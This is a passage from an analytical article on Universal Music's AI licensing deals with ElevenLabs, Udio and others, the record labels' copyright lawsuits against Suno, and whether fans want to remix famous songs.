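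Klay's licences could give it an advantage in mashups. A fan may well want to combine a Universal singer's vocal with a Sony backing track, and a service needs both companies' permission to offer that. Unless Sony or Warner signs with ElevenLabs, fans on its new platform won't be able to make many of the most obvious combinations.

Udio is probably ElevenLabs' closest competitor. *AI Music With Major-Label Support* describes Udio's new service as a paid platform where fans will generate music based on recordings by artists on Universal's labels. Both companies will therefore need permission from many of the same artists and will try to sell subscriptions to many of the same fans.

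### Why Universal licenses several rivals

Universal began making AI deals before its settlements. It signed with SoundLabs, the voice-conversion company, in June 2024, the same month it sued Suno and Udio. It has since signed with Udio, Klay, Stability AI, Spotify and ElevenLabs. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) also lists a licensing deal with the chip maker Nvidia, an investor in ElevenLabs.

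One reason to license so many companies is that nobody knows which service fans will like. If ElevenLabs, Udio and Klay each had an independent 30% chance of building a popular service, Universal would have a 30% chance of earning much by licensing only one and about a 66% chance by licensing all three. But their chances aren't independent. If fans turn out not to care about remixing, all three will fail, and the extra licences won't help Universal much.

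Having several licensees also gives Universal more bargaining power. If ElevenLabs asked for a lower rate at renewal, Universal could let the contract expire and still reach fans through Spotify or Udio. Universal would be in a much weaker position if one company had most of the users. But a licence is worth less to each company if its competitors can offer the same songs, so Universal probably has to accept a lower price from each.

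Universal may also be refusing to license Suno partly to protect the terms it has obtained elsewhere. Udio gave up downloads when it settled, and lost subscribers as a result. Suno still allows downloads but limits how many songs subscribers can download each month. If Universal licensed Suno on those terms, Udio could reasonably ask to restore downloads, and ElevenLabs might ask to allow them too. Some artists might also refuse to take part.

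#### The licences as evidence in court

The licences may also help Universal in court. A judge deciding whether copying is fair use must consider how it affects the potential market for the copied work. The labels argue in their complaint that Suno threatens both sales of recordings and "the future market for licensing sound recordings to generative AI companies". They filed it on 25 August 2026, just over two weeks before Universal announced its agreement with ElevenLabs. Each new licence makes it harder for Suno to argue that such a market doesn't exist or that licensing is impractical.

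This argument has some precedent. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York considered whether the oil company Texaco could photocopy journal articles for its researchers without paying. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm, partly because a clearing house already sold such licences. It limited this reasoning to markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The decision doesn't bind the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno case, but it shows why a record of actual contracts is useful.

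The usual objection is that this argument is circular, because a label loses a fee only if Suno needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. A few cautious newspapers might buy licences for writing book reviews, but that wouldn't mean reviewers without one had harmed the market. The licences are also less similar to Suno's conduct than they appear. Spotify's licence is for covers and remixes of chosen songs, and the ElevenLabs licence may not include training. Universal's agreement with Udio is better evidence because it covers training, though Udio agreed to it while being sued.

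Universal has good commercial reasons to sign licences apart from its lawsuit against Suno, and that case might never reach a judgment, so it would be wrong to conclude that it signs them mainly to win.

### The lawsuits against Suno

The original case against Suno by Universal, Sony and Warner named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno wouldn't say what it had trained on. Warner has since left the case. Universal and Sony later gained access to Suno's training data and asked to add 61,026 works. On 18 August 2026, Judge Dennis Saylor refused but suggested a separate suit, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They filed it on 18 September, naming 60,202 recordings.

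The number of recordings matters because US law allows damages for each infringed work without proof of the actual loss. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, in which case the court could award as little as $200 a work. It could award up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. The total for the 60,762 recordings in the two cases could therefore range from about $12 million to $9.1 billion. The higher figure exceeds the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. Courts sometimes treat an album as one work, which would reduce the total considerably.

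#### Copying from YouTube

Judge Saylor also allowed the labels to add a claim about how Suno obtained the recordings. Suno admits it took audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program for downloading videos. The labels allege this bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of each audio file behind a code that keeps changing.

US law prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a work but doesn't directly prohibit bypassing technology that only prevents copying. Anyone can listen to a song on YouTube without a password, so it isn't obvious which kind the cipher is. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Saylor reviewed earlier decisions on this distinction before allowing the claim. He later allowed a similar claim by another plaintiff. Suno also argues that the labels aren't entitled to bring the claim because the cipher belongs to YouTube.

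The labels argue that fair use is no defence to this claim. If they're right, Suno could win the argument about training and still have to pay for the downloading. The law allows up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if Suno bypassed the cipher once for every recording in both cases, it could owe about $152 million. It could probably survive paying that more easily than a large award for infringement.

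#### What happens next

On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he had decided in the first whether Suno's training was fair use. PayAuthors reports that on the same day he changed the first case's timetable. The two sides had until 20 November to gather facts on the circumvention claim. Their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and they must file any motions for a decision without a trial by 22 June 2027. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, when the ElevenLabs platform may already be open.

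Universal and Sony went to court to make DistroKid, which delivers independent artists' songs to streaming services, reveal how many AI songs it handles, according to *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026). They want to show that AI music is flooding streaming services. In their second complaint, the labels cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of harm if few people play the songs, so the labels will also need evidence about listening or lost sales.

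Suno wants Apple to testify about its talks with the labels and its data on streaming fraud. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026), Suno hopes the testimony will help it dispute the alleged market harm and support a defence called copyright misuse. Suno alleges that the labels have acted anticompetitively to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. If Suno proved this, the labels couldn't enforce the copyrights at issue while the misuse continued. Apple, which isn't a party to the case, has asked the court to cancel the demand.

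Suno faces other plaintiffs too. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts nine music cases against it in three American federal districts. Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reported new suits in November by groups that own rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, won its case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained its model on the six well-known songs in the case. Similar organisations in Denmark and Canada have also filed lawsuits.

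The American ruling will affect what ElevenLabs has to pay for its other products more than it affects the fan platform, which needs a licence for its remixes either way. If Suno wins on fair use, AI companies will have less reason to buy training licences, and the price of those licences will probably fall. If the labels win, the licences ElevenLabs already has will look cheap.

### Whether fans want to remix famous songs

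Universal and ElevenLabs gave no survey results or usage figures when they announced the platform. Public evidence of demand is indirect, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI music.

Suno's 12 million users show that many people will try making music with AI. But Suno's free plan includes ten songs a day, and the total counts people who used it once and never came back. The more than two million subscribers who pay at least $8 a month are better evidence of lasting demand. They are mainly paying to make new songs, though, and a wedding singer who needs a backing track or a teenager writing songs about school may have no interest in a fan platform.

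A more relevant figure comes from Udio, which says more than 90% of its users ask for the style of a favourite artist or song. This suggests that famous music attracts people who already use AI generators, but it is weak evidence about the much larger number of fans who don't. Someone who asks for a song "like Billie Eilish" may also want a new song rather than a remix of an old one.

ElevenLabs could provide better figures, because ElevenMusic already lets people remix independent music. It would be useful to know how many listeners make a remix and how many of them make another a month later. Those figures would be more useful than the number of artists on the app, which doesn't show whether anyone wants to remix their songs. They might still underestimate demand on the new platform, since a remix is more fun when the fan already loves the song.

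#### How many subscribers the platform would need

In the earlier example, 400,000 fans pay $5 a month and 60% of the money goes to rights holders, who would receive $14.4 million a year. If all of that went to Universal, it would add about 0.1% to the company's revenue. Adding 1% would take about four million subscribers, roughly twice as many as Suno has. Universal would still have to pay its artists and songwriters out of this money.

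Spotify could reach four million paying users much more easily than ElevenLabs. It already has more than 250 million paying subscribers, so it would need fewer than 2% of them to buy its remix tool. It also already has fans' playlists and payment details. ElevenLabs has to persuade fans to install another app, so it would need noticeably better remixing or something Spotify lacks, such as personalised vocals.

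The platform could still be worthwhile for ElevenLabs with far fewer users. It would show other labels that the company can handle famous music safely, and might help sell the company's other audio products. A small success would also give Universal evidence about what fans want before it negotiates larger deals.

#### Fandom or competition with the originals

Grainge hopes AI will bring artists and fans closer, which is plausible for at least some fans. Someone who spends an evening putting a new beat under a song will hear the vocal dozens of times, and may go back to the original album or buy a concert ticket. Angelo describes another hope, that letting fans play with AI may make it seem less mysterious. Fans might then be less hostile when artists use it.

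The labels make nearly the opposite case against Suno, whose songs they see as competition for the originals. They say in their complaint that even devoted ABBA fans would struggle to tell the vocals in some Suno songs from the band's, including one generated from the prompt "70s pop".

Universal can consistently hold both views. A Suno song can replace an ABBA recording on a playlist and earn ABBA nothing, while a licensed remix would stay inside the platform and earn money for the people behind the original. But a fan who spends an hour on licensed remixes still has an hour less to hear other artists, including new ones Universal is trying to promote.

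According to ArtistDirect, Universal and other major labels called earlier in 2026 for global charts to exclude "slop", or low-quality AI music. Yet plays of fans' AI remixes are expected to count towards the original songs on Spotify's charts, so an artist whose fans make many remixes could rise above one whose fans only listen.

Spotify could test whether remixing helps or harms the original songs. It could give the tool to a random half of the subscribers who ask for it, make the others wait three months, and compare how often each group plays the originals and other music. Simply comparing people who remix with people who don't would be misleading, because remixers are probably bigger fans to begin with. The test would be harder for ElevenLabs, because its users do most of their ordinary listening on other services. It would need data from Spotify or Apple, which may not want to help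 a competitor.

### Small developers and independent artists

A new company would struggle to copy ElevenLabs. Negotiating with several rights holders takes lawyers and time, and a major label may want a large advance before the company has any users. ElevenLabs could pay for this from its voice business, but a developer with five employees probably couldn't, even if its software made better remixes.

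Such a developer can still get licensed music for training. Journal of Cyber Policy's *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace* reports that several AI companies had signed up, and that deals made in May 2025 alone would bring participating artists and publishers more than $1.35 million a year. This music could be enough to build a song generator, since researchers have trained useful music models on small licensed collections. But it won't help a developer who wants to let fans remix famous songs, because only the owners of those songs can license them.

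Universal and Sony therefore have great influence over who can enter this market. They say in their complaint that they control "a great majority of the most commercially valuable sound recordings". Suno could cite that statement to support its monopoly argument, though owning many hits isn't unlawful in itself. Universal weakens this argument by licensing several competing services. The argument would look stronger if the labels agreed among themselves whom to license, which would be illegal in the United States if they did it to restrict competition.

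The labels have invested in Stability AI, so they may be tempted to offer it better terms than its competitors get. Outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the contracts are secret. ElevenLabs is probably large enough to complain or walk away, but a start-up might never hear back from the labels.

Distributors can also put pressure on developers. When Believe licensed ElevenLabs and Udio in April 2026, it and TuneCore began blocking tracks made with unlicensed generators, including Suno. Music Business Worldwide quotes Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, as saying that the company's detection software was "99% reliable" and could identify which model had made a track. Just over four months later, Believe signed a licensing deal with Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe*.

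That sequence worked out well for Believe, which could offer Suno both music and a way for Suno's users to release their songs. It shows that independent companies have some bargaining power when they act together. But Suno could afford a licence. If a small developer's generator were blocked, its customers might move to a licensed competitor before the developer could negotiate a licence.

Independent artists also have access to AI licensing. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe signed with ElevenLabs before Universal did, and Kobalt obtained unusually good terms for songwriters. Believe (2026) says its artists and labels can also opt in to new products it creates with Suno. Forsgren (2026) announced in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Google would offer its music software to artists who distribute through Believe and TuneCore.

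Independent artists may get less attention. ElevenLabs has good reason to put most of its marketing behind songs people already know, and ElevenMusic could become the less important of its two music apps. The companies haven't said whether independent artists can join the new platform. If they can, a little-known band could reach a star's fans through a mashup, which fans couldn't make if the two artists were on separate platforms.
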